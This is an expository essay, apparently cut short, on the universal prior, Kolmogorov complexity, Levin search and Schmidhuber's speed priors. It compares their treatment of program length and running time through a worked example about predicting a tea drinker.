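# The speed prior and simplicity-weighted explanations of what agents do

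## Explanations as programs, and the preference for short ones

A prior is the set of probabilities that someone gives to competing explanations before looking at the data. The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, treats each explanation as a computer program and gives more probability to shorter programs. Speed priors, the first of which Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2002, also take into account how long a program takes to run. Both kinds of prior are relevant to explaining the behaviour of an agent, which is anything that makes choices, such as a person, an animal or a piece of software. Many explanations fit the same record of an agent's behaviour, so the record alone is not enough to choose among them.

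If a person drank tea on 900 of 1,000 mornings and coffee on the other 100, one explanation is a literal list of each morning's drink. The list fits perfectly but gives no forecast for the next morning. Another explanation is "tea with probability 0.9", with each morning independent of the last. This gives a forecast but doesn't explain why the coffee fell on those particular mornings. There may also be an undiscovered rule that predicts some or all of the coffee mornings. Most people would readily rank "tea with probability 0.9" above the list. Solomonoff's theory expresses that judgement as arithmetic, which makes its basis easier to see.

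### What each explanation costs in bits

A bit is one binary digit, and n bits can tell apart 2^n possibilities. If 1 stands for tea and 0 for coffee, the record becomes a string of 1,000 bits. The list therefore takes 1,000 bits, plus a short instruction to print what follows, which we ignore here.

The cost of the probabilistic rule takes one more idea. Suppose a code gives each possible event its own string of bits. A codeword of n bits uses up a fraction 2^-n of the room in the code, since each further bit halves the room that is left. If the code shares out the room in proportion to probability, an event of probability P gets a codeword of about -log2 P bits. Information theorists call this number the surprise of the event. A tea morning carries -log2 0.9 = 0.152 bits of surprise and a coffee morning -log2 0.1 = 3.322 bits. Over the whole record that makes

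900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.322 ≈ 137 + 332 = 469 bits.

Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.469 bits a morning. This is the entropy, or average surprise, of a 90-to-10 choice, which is -0.9 log2 0.9 - 0.1 log2 0.1. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. If the person chooses at 90 to 10, independently each day, no code can average fewer bits than the entropy of that choice.

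Writing down the rule itself also takes, say, 40 bits. The true number depends on the programming language, and this dependence causes a good deal of trouble later on.

| Explanation | Program (bits) | Surprise (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal list | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| "Tea with probability 0.9" | 40 | 469 | 509 |
| A rule not yet found | unknown | unknown | wins if below 509 |

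"Tea with probability 0.5" would do no better than the list, because encoding each morning's drink would still take one bit, whatever the person drinks.

Adding program and surprise together is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an explanation h after seeing data x:

P(h | x) = P(h) × P(x | h) / P(x).

This is the prior probability of h times the probability h gave to the data, divided by a number that is the same for every explanation. Suppose the prior probability is 2^-|p|, where |p| is the length in bits of the program p that states the explanation. Multiplying the probabilities then amounts to adding the bits. The list scores 2^-1000 × 1 and the rule scores 2^-40 × 2^-469 = 2^-509, so the odds in favour of the rule are 2^491 to one, or roughly 10^148 to one. All of this is ordinary probability theory except the prior 2^-|p|, so the case for preferring the short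 explanation depends on that choice of prior.

### A prior over all programs

Solomonoff's proposal gives every program p the weight 2^-|p|. For the weights to behave like probabilities, the programs have to be prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. There are two strings of length 1, each of weight 1/2, four of length 2, each of weight 1/4, and so on. If all of them counted as programs, every length would contribute a total of 1 and the sum would grow without limit. If a computer's input comes from fair coin flips, the chance that the flips begin with a given program p is 2^-|p|. Because the programs are prefix-free, no sequence of flips can begin with two different ones, so the weights add up to at most 1. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) gives this as the reason for requiring prefix-free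 programs.

The programs run on a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program written for any other computer after a fixed translation. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

K(x) = min{ |p| : U(p) = x }.

A deterministic program can carry a rule like "tea with probability 0.9" by using it to decode the program's input. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, describe a decoder that reads its input as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. The interval from 0 to 0.9 stands for tea on the first morning, and the interval from 0.9 to 1 stands for coffee. As soon as the digits read so far place the number inside one of the intervals, the decoder prints that drink, splits the interval again at 90 to 10, and reads on. After 1,000 mornings, the interval for the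 actual record has a width equal to the record's probability, about 2^-469, and identifying it takes at most two digits more than the record's surprise. The probabilistic explanation therefore corresponds to a 40-bit rule followed by up to 471 digits that specify the record. So K of the record is at most about 511 bits, plus a few more for stopping at the right place.

The universal prior adds up the weights of all the programs that produce the data:

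M(x) = sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p whose output starts with x.

The sum counts a program only if the machine has read all of it, and no more, by the time it has printed x. Otherwise the sum would also count every continuation of that program. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, suggests thinking of M(x) roughly as the chance that U prints x when its input is random bits, and points out two assumptions in the formula: a string scores higher if its programs are shorter, and higher if it has more of them. Running time does not affect the score. Given a record x, the probability of tea the next morning is M(x followed by 1) / M(x).

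In practice, short programs dominate the sum. If the prior counts only programs that print exactly x and then stop, -log2 of the sum equals K(x) up to a constant. This is the coding theorem. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction* that the match is slightly looser for M itself. Some programs print the record and then run forever without printing anything else, so the probabilities of tea and coffee tomorrow can add up to less than 1. One can rescale them or read the missing part as the probability that the record ends, and the choice makes very little difference to what follows.

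### Why M predicts well

M's main advantage is that, for any computable probability distribution μ over records, M is never smaller than some positive constant times μ. For example, μ could be the distribution given by "tea with probability 0.9". Researchers call this property dominance.

1. Some machine T turns random bits into records with exactly the probabilities that μ gives. The decoder above is one.
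2. U can imitate T after reading a fixed string c, which contains a description of T.
3. If an input s makes T print x, then c followed by s makes U print x. This program has length |c| + |s|, so its weight is 2^-|c| × 2^-|s|. Adding over all such inputs s gives 2^-|c| × μ(x).
4. M(x) is the sum over these programs and all others, so M(x) ≥ 2^-|c| × μ(x).

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states the inequality in this form, and Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, uses it to derive a limit on prediction error in a few lines. Take -log2 of both sides:

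-log2 M(x) ≤ -log2 μ(x) + |c|.

The left side, -log2 M(x), is the total surprise of the daily forecasts, because the probability of a whole record is the product of the forecasts for each morning given the mornings before. This total is called the log loss, a standard score for probabilistic forecasts. With |c| = 40, someone who forecasts the tea drinker with M has at most 469 + 40 = 509 bits of surprise over the 1,000 mornings. If the record ran to 100,000 mornings in the same proportions, the limit would be 46,900 + 40. The 40 bits for the rule are added only once, so the average excess per morning shrinks towards zero as the record grows.

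The inequality holds on every record, whether or not the person's choices resemble rolls of a die. Sterkenburg distinguishes two things one might want from a forecasting method. The first is that it should do almost as well as any computable rival on any data, which the log-loss bound guarantees. The second is that it should converge on the truth if the data come from some computable distribution. M does this too, with probability 1. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the total expected prediction error is finite in that case.

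If the behaviour follows a deterministic rule, the bound also limits the number of mistakes. The right μ gives the record probability 1, so the total surprise is at most the length of the shortest program for the rule. Each wrong forecast gave the actual drink a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit of surprise, so the number of wrong forecasts cannot exceed the program's length in bits. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, state the limit as K(x) errors and add that it guarantees nothing over m steps if the shortest program is longer than m bits.

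That caution applies to noisy behaviour as well. Someone who forecasts tea with probability 0.8 when the true probability is 0.9 incurs about 0.053 bits of extra surprise per morning on average. An allowance of 40 bits would cover about 755 such mornings, which is most of the record. The theorem guarantees that the errors eventually run out, but for a rule of ordinary length this may take a couple of years.

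### Why nobody can compute M

To find the shortest program for the record, one could run every program of fewer than 509 bits and see which of them print it. After any given time some will still be running, and because of the halting problem, no general method can separate those that will eventually print the record from those that never will. A file compressor that shrinks the record to 520 bits shows that K is at most 520 plus the length of the decompressor, but failing to shrink it further does not show that no shorter program exists. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) notes that compression yields only upper limits on K. For the tea drinker, this means that no computation could ever rule out the third explanation in general, because a short rule behind the coffee mornings may exist however long people have searched without finding one.

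M can likewise be approximated by running all programs side by side and adding 2^-|p| each time a program p prints the record x. The running total climbs towards M(x) and never passes it, but nobody can tell how far it still has to go. The forecasts are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such totals. An approximation to a forecast can move up and down, and a later value need not be closer to the truth than an earlier one. Sterkenburg proves that the forecasts, unlike M, cannot be approximated from below.

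No change of definition can keep the error bound and remove the incomputability. This follows from an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. Suppose a computer could run a forecasting method that learns every computable pattern. A contrary tea drinker could run the same program each morning and then choose a drink that the forecast had given a probability of one half or less. These choices would follow a computable rule, yet the method would never give more than one half to what actually happens, so it would fail to learn a computable pattern. The 2020 introduction to quantum algorithms also reports a 2003 result of Solomonoff's that any distribution with M's error bound must be incomputable.

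### Whether short means probable

The theory does not specify which universal machine U to use as the reference machine. Any two universal machines U and V can simulate each other, so a program for one becomes a program for the other when a fixed-length translator is added to the front. K on U and K on V therefore differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string, and the two versions of M differ by at most a constant factor. This is the invariance theorem, and it is why people speak of "the" Kolmogorov complexity. The theorem does not limit how large the constant can be.

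*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives an extreme example of how much a string's probability can depend on the choice of machine. Suppose s is the result of a million coin tosses. On a natural machine, s almost certainly has no short program, and its probability is about 2^-1,000,000. A second machine could print s when its input is 0, and otherwise discard a leading 1 and behave like the first machine. This second machine is also universal, but it gives s a probability of more than one half.

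The same trick works on the tea drinker. Let V print the exact record followed by coffee forever when its input is 0, and let it run U on the remaining input when the first digit is 1. On V the list takes one bit, and "tea with probability 0.9" takes 510. Someone using V's prior would be almost certain of coffee on morning 1,001. If the person then drinks tea, the rigged program is ruled out, and from then on V's forecasts are the same as U's. Over the whole run V's total surprise is at most one bit more than U's, because its forecasts were nearly perfect for the first 1,000 mornings. V therefore comfortably satisfies the error bound, which limits only the total error, even though its forecast for morning 1,001 is absurd.

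Neth connects this with Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman defined a colour word, "grue", that applies to green things already observed and blue things not yet observed. All emeralds seen so far are both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, the next one observed will be blue. "Green" looks simpler only to someone whose language has "green" as a basic word. Similarly, a string of ten zeros followed by ones is more complex than a string of zeros on what Neth calls a natural machine, but less complex on a "gruesome" one. The theory gives no reason to prefer the natural machine.

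The usual reply, made by Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, is that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, since the forecasts become independent of U as the record grows. This is true with probability 1, though not on every conceivable sequence. But what counts as short depends on the constant, and 1,000 mornings is short if the machine has this very record built into it.

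Whether the machine is chosen before or after the record matters a great deal. Sterkenburg notes that the complexities per symbol on two machines fixed in advance converge as the record grows, whereas machines chosen after the record can make the difference anything one likes. Müller's bad machine is chosen after the record. To see how much protection fixing the machine first gives, suppose the person does choose at 90 to 10. A record whose shortest program on V is at least d bits shorter than its surprise has probability at most 2^-d × 2^-K(x), with K measured on V. The weights 2^-K(x) add up to at most 1, so the chance of getting any such record is at most 2^-d. For d = 50 that is less than one in 10^15. A machine that makes the literal list look short was therefore almost certainly designed by someone who already had the list, and the verdict against the list seems safe.

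The protection does not extend to close contests. Suppose two rules leave the same surprise, and one takes 40 bits on U while the other takes 55. The odds on U favor the shorter rule by about 33,000 to one, but a different set of basic instructions, chosen in good faith, could shift either length by 15 bits. *Realism about the external world* (2026) counts a conclusion as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine. By that strict standard, the theory does not rank the 40-bit rule above the 55-bit one. It also does not strictly rank the list below either rule, since the rigged machine V is universal too.

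Researchers have tried several ways to do better than this. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, lists the dependence on U and the prediction of short sequences among the open problems of Solomonoff's approach, and suggests supplying prior knowledge as an extra input. Rathmanner and Hutter more concretely propose placing everything already known in front of the data, so that the combined string is long. For the tea drinker, that would mean starting with a large store of facts about people, calendars and kitchens. This looks like the most useful of the replies in practice, because it makes the forecasts depend on shared evidence, and a machine rigged to defeat it would need much more built in. But it also gives up judging an explanation by its length alone, since anything already in the background knowledge adds almost nothing to that length.

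Müller hoped to find out which machines are natural by letting them emulate one another. His bad machine turns into the good one after reading a single bit, while the good one needs a million bits to turn into the bad one. This suggests a random walk in which each universal machine reads random bits and becomes whatever machine those bits make it emulate. If the walk settled into fixed long-run frequencies, unnatural machines would get low frequencies, and one could average over all machines, weighted by frequency. Müller proved that the walk does not settle. There are chains of machines, each of which emulates slightly altered copies of itself with probability close to 1, and a walk that enters such a chain may never leave. He also thinks every similar attempt must fail, because one can always rename the things that the strings describe. For example, recording each morning as "same as yesterday"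 or "different from yesterday" is as faithful as recording tea or coffee, but it assigns different complexities to the same behaviour.

Averaging over machines without Müller's weights does not help much either. Young proved that any such mixture is itself the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine, provided that it gives every universal machine some weight and that a computer can approximate the weights from below, so the arbitrary choice moves from the machine to the weights. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes the more modest proposal that everyone agree on one "Schelling point" machine, which stands out enough that people would converge on it without negotiation. People could still write programs in their preferred languages, but they would explicitly count the length of the interpreters. This agreement would keep the constants small and make results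 comparable, but it would not show that explanations which are short on the agreed machine are more likely to be true.

All of these replies concern forecasting, where the forecaster finds out each morning what the person drank. Leike and Hutter show that the situation is worse for agents that act on a universal prior. They study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which picks the actions with the highest expected reward under such a prior. For any computable policy (a full rule for what to do in each situation), they construct a universal prior that gives heavy weight to a world that looks normal while the agent follows the policy, but where rewards stop forever once it departs from it. AIXI then follows the policy as long as the expected reward stays above some small threshold, so it never finds out that departing would not have ended the rewards. An error bound that holds across machines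 depends on observations correcting the forecaster's mistakes, and an agent can avoid the observations that would correct its own.

Sterkenburg raises a different doubt, about whether the theory's results depend on simplicity. The error bound comes from dominance, which requires only that every computable hypothesis have some positive weight. If a hypothesis has weight w instead of 2^-|c|, the limit on extra surprise becomes -log2 w. A prior that ranked many complex hypotheses above simple ones would therefore also have a finite bound for each hypothesis. Sterkenburg also cites a theorem that the same family of priors can be defined using random inputs other than fair coin flips, in which case the link between short programs and high weight is no longer visible. On his reading, the theory supports including every hypothesis but does not support Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer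 simple hypotheses.

Some preference for short programs is unavoidable in the long run, whatever the language. The weights add up to at most 1, so at most 2^k hypotheses can have a weight of 2^-k or more, and nearly all long programs must have tiny weights. But this constraint on the whole infinite list does not fix the order of any particular handful of explanations, which is the order that matters to someone trying to understand a tea drinker. Sterkenburg's objection seems right against the claim that the theory justifies Occam's razor. It is weaker against using code length to compare explanations, provided that the language is stated and the difference in length is large.

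Neth's dilemma combines the two main weaknesses of M, its dependence on the machine and its incomputability. Defenders answer the first by appealing to long-run convergence and the second by appealing to approximations, such as a search for short programs that stops after a fixed time. Neth argues that they cannot use both answers. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation that is a proper probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and different approximations may exclude different sequences. The theorem that guarantees convergence requires the two priors to agree on what has probability zero. Without that agreement, two forecasters' predictions may never converge, even if they see the same observations forever. A 2018 result of Nielsen and Stewart implies that at least one of the forecasters must then give some probability to their ending up in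 maximal disagreement.

One could require all acceptable approximations to exclude the same sequences. Neth replies that this would assume something about the world beyond computability, which M was supposed to avoid. This reply is hard to rebut if M is claimed to be a universal method of inference. Someone who only wants a usable prior may accept the extra assumption, as long as it is clear which patterns the prior excludes. Patterns that take a very long time to compute are an obvious candidate.

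## The speed priors: charging for running time as well as length

Under M, two programs of the same length have the same weight, even if one prints the tea record in a thousand steps and the other would need longer than the age of the universe. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objects that M therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. A speed prior lowers a program's weight as its running time grows. It needs a rule for how much extra running time counts the same as one extra bit of length, and the usual rule comes from a search method Leonid Levin published in 1973.

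### Levin search and Levin complexity

Levin search is for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding a program that prints the tea record is such a problem, because anyone can compare a program's output with the record. The method runs all programs in parallel, giving each program p a fraction 2^-|p| of the total time, and stops at the first output that passes the check. Hutter (2002) notes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that the check is essential, because an arbitrary program can output anything.

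Suppose that p solves the problem in t steps, including the check. Because p gets only a fraction 2^-|p| of the time, the search may need 2^|p| × t steps to reach its answer. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives Levin's bound in this form. Nobody has to know p in advance, and for a fixed p the factor 2^|p| does not depend on how hard the particular problem is. But the factor is enormous, about 10^30 for a 100-bit program.

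The logarithm of 2^|p| × t is |p| + log2 t. The Levin complexity of a string x is the smallest value this sum can take:

Kt(x) = min{ |p| + log2 t(p, x) : p prints x },

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. So Kt is roughly the logarithm of the time Levin search needs to find a program for x. One extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time and doubles the wait for its answer. A doubling of the running time also doubles the wait. This is why Kt treats one bit and one doubling as equal.

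Unlike K, Kt is computable. Once a search has found a program whose length plus log₂ running time is, say, 1,010, any better program must be shorter than 1,010 bits and finish in fewer than 2^1010 steps. There are finitely many such programs, and one can stop each of them at the time limit without knowing whether it would ever have halted.

### FAST and the postulate

Schmidhuber's speed prior grew out of a version of Levin search that has nothing to look for. Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, calls it FAST. It goes through phases 1, 2, 3 and so on, and in phase i it runs every program of length at most i for 2^(i-|p|) steps and writes down whatever comes out. The first four phases allot these numbers of steps to each program:

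| Phase | 1-bit programs | 2-bit programs | 3-bit programs | 4-bit programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Every program restarts from the beginning in each phase. This wastes little computation, because each phase is about twice as long as the one before. With prefix-free programs, the fractions 2^-|p| add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps.

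A program p prints x in phase i exactly when t(p, x) ≤ 2^(i-|p|), or equivalently |p| + log2 t(p, x) ≤ i. Therefore x first appears in phase Kt(x), rounded up to a whole number. Schmidhuber compares FAST with a program that lists all strings in order of size. If the person drinks tea every morning, the listing program prints the record of n mornings only after about 2^n other strings. FAST prints it after a number of steps proportional to n, because some short program prints tea forever.

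FAST's phases also produce the running total that approximates M(x) from below, but no computable rule identifies a phase by which that total is close to M(x). Schmidhuber suggests thinking of M as the result of picking a phase at random from a distribution that gives zero probability to every phase whose number a computer could work out. He considers this computationally unreasonable and instead postulates that the total prior probability of all data that the most efficient method cannot compute within time t should be inversely proportional to t. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) loosens this to "at most" inversely proportional and refers to any method of computation. Schmidhuber adopts the postulate because a machine generating the data would presumably have limited resources.

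Since each phase of FAST takes about twice as long as the last, the postulate suggests giving each phase half the probability of the last. That is the definition of Schmidhuber's prior:

S_Fast(x) = sum over i = 1, 2, 3, … of 2^-i × (sum of 2^-|p| over all p that print x in phase i).

Schmidhuber also describes S_Fast as the output of a coin-tossing procedure called GUESS.

1. Toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, set a limit of 2^i steps.
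2. Run the universal machine. Whenever it needs another bit of program, toss the coin to supply the bit, and halve the limit.
3. Stop when the number of steps so far exceeds the limit.

S_Fast(x) is the probability that the output of GUESS starts with x. The first stage takes i tosses with probability 2^-i, the weight of phase i, and sets a limit of 2^i steps. By the time the machine has read all of p, the limit has shrunk to 2^(i-|p|), the time FAST allots to p in that phase. The average running time of GUESS is infinite because a limit of 2^i has probability 2^-i, so each value of i adds the same amount to the average. The 2003 version starts with a limit of one step. Each time the limit runs out, a coin toss decides whether to double it or stop, so the final limit doesn't have to be set at the start.

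### Two priors with different charges for length

For GUESS to produce x by running p, its coin flips must produce every bit of p, which has probability 2^-|p|. The initial limit must also be large enough to allow t(p, x) steps after being halved |p| times. That requires i to be at least |p| + log2 t(p, x), which has a probability of about 2^-|p| / t(p, x). Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 2^(-2|p|) / t(p, x), so S_Fast penalizes length twice.

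The phases give the same answer with the constant made explicit. Suppose that p first prints x in phase i. It prints x again in every later phase, so its total contribution is

2^-|p| × (2^-i + 2^-(i+1) + 2^-(i+2) + …) = 2 × 2^-i × 2^-|p|.

Here i is |p| + log2 t(p, x) rounded up, so 2^-i lies between half of 2^-|p| / t(p, x) and the whole of it. The contribution of p is therefore between one and two times 2^(-2|p|) / t(p, x). Adding over all programs, and ignoring a factor of at most two,

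S_Fast(x) ≈ sum of 2^(-2|p|) / t(p, x) over all p that print x.

Filan and colleagues proved this equivalence and proposed a second prior that uses the cost in Kt directly:

S_Kt(x) = sum of 2^-|p| / t(p, x) over all p that print x.

They also rewrote S_Kt, up to a constant factor, as the sum over i of 2^-i times the number of programs that print x in phase i. A program p enters the sums for S_Kt and S_Fast in the same phase, but it counts as 1 in S_Kt and as 2^-|p| in S_Fast.

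S_Fast, which Schmidhuber named the speed prior, penalizes each program by twice its length plus the logarithm of its running time. Popular summaries often give the penalty as length plus the logarithm of time, which is the cost in Kt and gives the weights in S_Kt. The two are easy to confuse because Schmidhuber defined S_Fast through phases and never wrote out its weight per program in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. He also showed there that S_Fast(x) is at most about 2^-Kt(x), and he recommended predicting the continuation with the smallest Kt. But S_Fast(x) can be far below that bound when the best program for x is long.

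### Two rules on which the priors disagree

Suppose two programs each reproduce all 1,000 of the tea drinker's mornings exactly. Program A is 100 bits long and takes 2^50 steps, while program B is 120 bits long and takes 2^20 steps. On a computer that does a billion steps a second, A runs for about 13 days and B for about a thousandth of a second. The penalties below are in bits, and a difference of d bits means odds of 2^d to one.

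| Prior | Cost of A | Cost of B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 100 | 120 | about a million to one for A |
| S_Kt | 100 + 50 = 150 | 120 + 20 = 140 | about 1,000 to one for B |
| S_Fast | 200 + 50 = 250 | 240 + 20 = 260 | about 1,000 to one for A |

B first appears in phase 140 of FAST and A in phase 150. Under S_Kt, only this ten-phase difference matters, and it favors B by a factor of 2^10. Under S_Fast, each appearance of A counts 2^20 times as much as one of B, which offsets A's later start.

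Suppose one rule is d bits longer than another but runs 2^s times as fast. M never favours the longer rule. S_Kt favours it if d is less than s, and S_Fast favours it only if d is less than s/2. B is 20 bits longer than A and runs 2^30 times as fast, so S_Kt favours B and S_Fast favours A.

The disagreement can extend to forecasts. If A continues the record with tea, B continues it with coffee, and no other program has comparable weight, then M and S_Fast forecast tea on morning 1,001, while S_Kt forecasts coffee. Choosing the continuation with the smallest Kt would also give coffee, which differs from S_Fast's forecast.

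These odds depend on the reference machine, and counting running time makes them depend on it more. Changing the machine adds at most a constant number of bits to the lengths, but it can add more than a constant to the logarithms of the running times. Filan and colleagues assume that one machine can simulate another with only polynomial slowdown, so t steps may become t^2 or t^3. Squaring a running time doubles its logarithm. Schmidhuber specifies machines with several work tapes because a single-tape machine can be quadratically slower. If every running time were squared, A would take 2^100 steps and B 2^40, and their totals under S_Fast would be 300 and 280 bits. S_Fast would then favor B, even though neither rule had changed. A ten-bit lead under a speed prior therefore means little unless we have also settled how to count steps.

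For very long records, the choice between a short program and a fast one may disappear. Hutter constructed a program that takes the specification of a function and searches through proofs for faster ways to compute it, while running the fastest program it has proved correct so far. If A and B provably print the same sequence forever, and B has a provable and easily computed time limit, one can add this search routine to A. The result is longer than A by a fixed amount, and for long enough records its running time is at most about five times B's limit. Hutter concludes that the fastest program for a function is also among the shortest that provably compute it. But the time needed to find the proof, though it doesn't depend on the record's length, grows exponentially with the proof's length. The method is therefore impractical even for a proof of a few hundred bits, and for a record of 1,000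 mornings one still has to choose between A and B.

### Two properties of speed priors

Schmidhuber's prior has two properties that justify its name. Filan and colleagues proved that S_Kt has them too, and knew of no other distributions with both properties.

The first is the postulate's limit on the total probability of all strings that no program can print within t steps. If a record is too slow to print, every longer record that begins with it is also too slow, so each one need only be counted at the first morning where it becomes too slow. Each program for such a record runs for more than t steps, so its weight in S_Kt is less than 2^-|p| / t. None of these programs is the beginning of another, so their values of 2^-|p| add up to at most 1. The total probability of all the slow strings is therefore at most 1/t.

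S_Fast satisfies the same limit up to a factor of two. A program that runs for more than t steps can finish only in phases numbered above log2 t, and the weights of those phases add up to less than 2/t. The "at most" form of the postulate is therefore no basis for choosing between the two priors and, in particular, no reason to penalize length twice.

This limit has the odd consequence that long records are unlikely from the outset. Printing n mornings takes at least n steps, so all records of more than 1,000 mornings together have a probability of at most 1/1000 under S_Kt. Schmidhuber accepts the same conclusion for the universe, giving it a probability of at most 2^-n of lasting 2^n times as long as it has so far. Someone who only wants to forecast the next drink can rescale the probabilities of tea and coffee to add up to 1, as with M.

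The second property concerns how programs compete as the data grow. Suppose a program p* prints the first n symbols of a sequence within f(n) steps, for every n. Consider all the programs that print the same n symbols but take at least g(n) steps, where g grows faster than f.

- The slow programs together have a weight in S_Kt of at most 1/g(n), because each of them has a weight of at most 2^-|p| / g(n).
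- The program p* alone has a weight of at least 2^-|p*| / f(n).

The ratio of the slow programs' weight to the weight of p* is therefore at most 2^|p*| × f(n) / g(n). This goes to zero as n grows, because g grows faster than f. The same argument works for S_Fast with a larger constant, roughly 2^(2|p*|) instead of 2^|p*|.

This may take a very long time to matter. Suppose p* has 40 bits and takes n steps for a record of n mornings. If the slow programs take n^2 steps, the fraction is at most 2^40 / n, a bound that is uninformative until the record is about 10^12 mornings long, or three billion years. If the slow programs take 2^n steps, the fraction is already below one in 10,000 after 60 mornings. For records of human length, the theorem therefore removes programs whose running time grows exponentially but not the moderately slow ones. It also makes the strong assumption that one fixed program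 goes on printing the tea drinker's sequence forever.

### Why time enters as a logarithm

Levin search gives a reason to trade one bit of length for one doubling of running time, but other rates are possible. In *Frontier Search*, Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues studied search methods for a wide range of them. Someone who wants a compact description and will use it once might raise the length to a power above 1 before adding log2 t, while someone who expects to run the program often might take a root of the length. If the length is squared, the total is 10,050 for A and 14,420 for B. With a square root, the total is 60 for A and about 31 for B. S_Fast, which multiplies the length by two, also belongs to this family.

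Length would hardly matter if the prior added one bit for every step, a seemingly simpler choice that would give a program the weight 2^-(|p| + t). A's total would be over 10^15 bits, nearly all of it for time, and B's about a million. The literal list of drinks would also rank above the rule "tea with probability 0.9". The list has 1,000 bits and takes roughly 1,000 steps to read and print, for a total of about 2,000. The rule has about 511 bits, including the digits that pick out the actual record, but the decoder has to do some arithmetic for each morning. If that takes 100 steps a morning, the rule's total is more than 100,000. Under S_Kt, the list's total is about 1,010 and the rule's about 528, so the rule stays well ahead.

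Penalising running time alone would be even worse. Printing 1,000 drinks takes at least 1,000 steps, and a program that stores the list comes about as close to that minimum as any program can. A list that continues with tea on morning 1,001 is just as fast as one that continues with coffee. A prior based only on speed would therefore favour memorising the past and give both lists equal weight, so it couldn't predict the next drink.

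The same problem arises for an agent's policy. Suppose the person's choice depends on 20 yes-or-no facts about the morning, such as whether it is raining and whether there is milk. A table with an answer for every combination needs 2^20 entries, or about a million bits, and the machine needs about a million steps to read it in. Suppose also that a 100-bit procedure gives the same answers. If each step is penalized as much as a bit of length, the table gets more weight once the procedure takes more than about two million steps, which a modern computer can run in a few milliseconds. Under S_Kt, the table gets more weight only if the procedure takes more than about 2^1,000,000 steps. Because S_Kt penalizes only the logarithm of running time, a short rule can require a lot of computation and still get more weight than a table.

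A search over programs also has to account for both length and speed. Sun and colleagues' method always runs whichever program step has the lowest cost. If the cost is length alone, the method can run the first program forever without trying a second. If the cost is essentially the number of steps taken so far, it runs one step of each program and never returns to any of them, because there is always another program to start. A usable cost has to rise both along the list of programs and with the time spent on each.

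Among the cost functions that work, the choice affects how long the search takes. Suppose the best program is number i in the list and takes t steps. With the cost function 2^i × t, which corresponds to Levin's trade-off for a simple way of encoding the programs, the total search time for a fixed i grows in proportion to t. With i × t, it can grow as t × log t. With t × (i + t), which penalizes each further step more the longer a program has run, it grows at least as t^2. A harsher penalty for slowness can therefore make the search slower, because the method has to try many more programs briefly before letting any run for long.

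### Logical depth and hard time limits

Charles Bennett's logical depth also combines length and time. Schmidhuber summarises the depth of x as the running time of the shortest program for x. If A is the shortest program for the tea record, the record's depth is 2^50, even though B prints it in 2^20 steps. A record of tea every morning is shallow, because its shortest program is quick. A record of 1,000 fair coin flips is almost certainly shallow too, because its shortest program is little more than the list. Depth by itself does not lower a record's probability. M can give a deep record a high probability, whereas S_Kt will do so only if some program for it has both moderate length and moderate speed.

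One could instead set a time limit and ignore all programs that exceed it, but the result would depend entirely on where the limit falls relative to 2^50 steps. With a limit of 2^30 steps, only B would get any weight. With a limit of 2^51, both would get weight, and a prior based on length would favour A by a million to one. Hutter mentions an agent based on this idea that does at least as well as any other agent within a time limit t and a size limit l. Its computing time is of the order of t × 2^l.

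Vladimir Vovk's 1989 predictor, which Filan and colleagues contrast with S_Kt, limits hypotheses with two functions that are chosen in advance and grow with the length of the record. For a record of n symbols, the first function limits how many bits of a program a hypothesis may use to compute the record's probability, and the second limits how many steps it may take. Vovk proved that if the first function grows logarithmically, the second grows polynomially, and both are easy to compute, then a single polynomial-time predictor can predict data from every hypothesis within the limits.

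The guarantee covers only the limits chosen at the start. At 1,000 mornings, 2^50 steps is close to n^5. If A's running time keeps growing at that rate, a predictor with a time limit of n^3 may never learn A's rule, however long the record gets. A limit of n^6 would cover A's rule, but not one that takes n^7 steps. S_Kt covers every polynomial at once, but as a result it cannot itself run in polynomial time. Under S_Kt, a rule that takes a thousand times as long as its rival starts about ten bits behind, and enough evidence can make up the difference.

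## When a slow explanation deserves less belief

A ten-bit penalty for running time makes a rule about a thousand times less probable before anyone has looked at the data, so it needs a justification. People who favour such a penalty have offered three. The first is practical, since nobody can forecast with a program that takes too long to run. The second is the claim that whatever produced the data had limited resources. The third is that the penalty protects against certain programs that may do well under M but that a forecaster would have reason to distrust.

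### Limits on our own computers

A forecaster who can't spare the 13 days Program A takes to run can reasonably stop the search, but should treat A as unexamined rather than improbable. On a computer a thousand times faster, A would take 19 minutes. Buying that computer would give us no evidence about the person, so it shouldn't change how probable A is.

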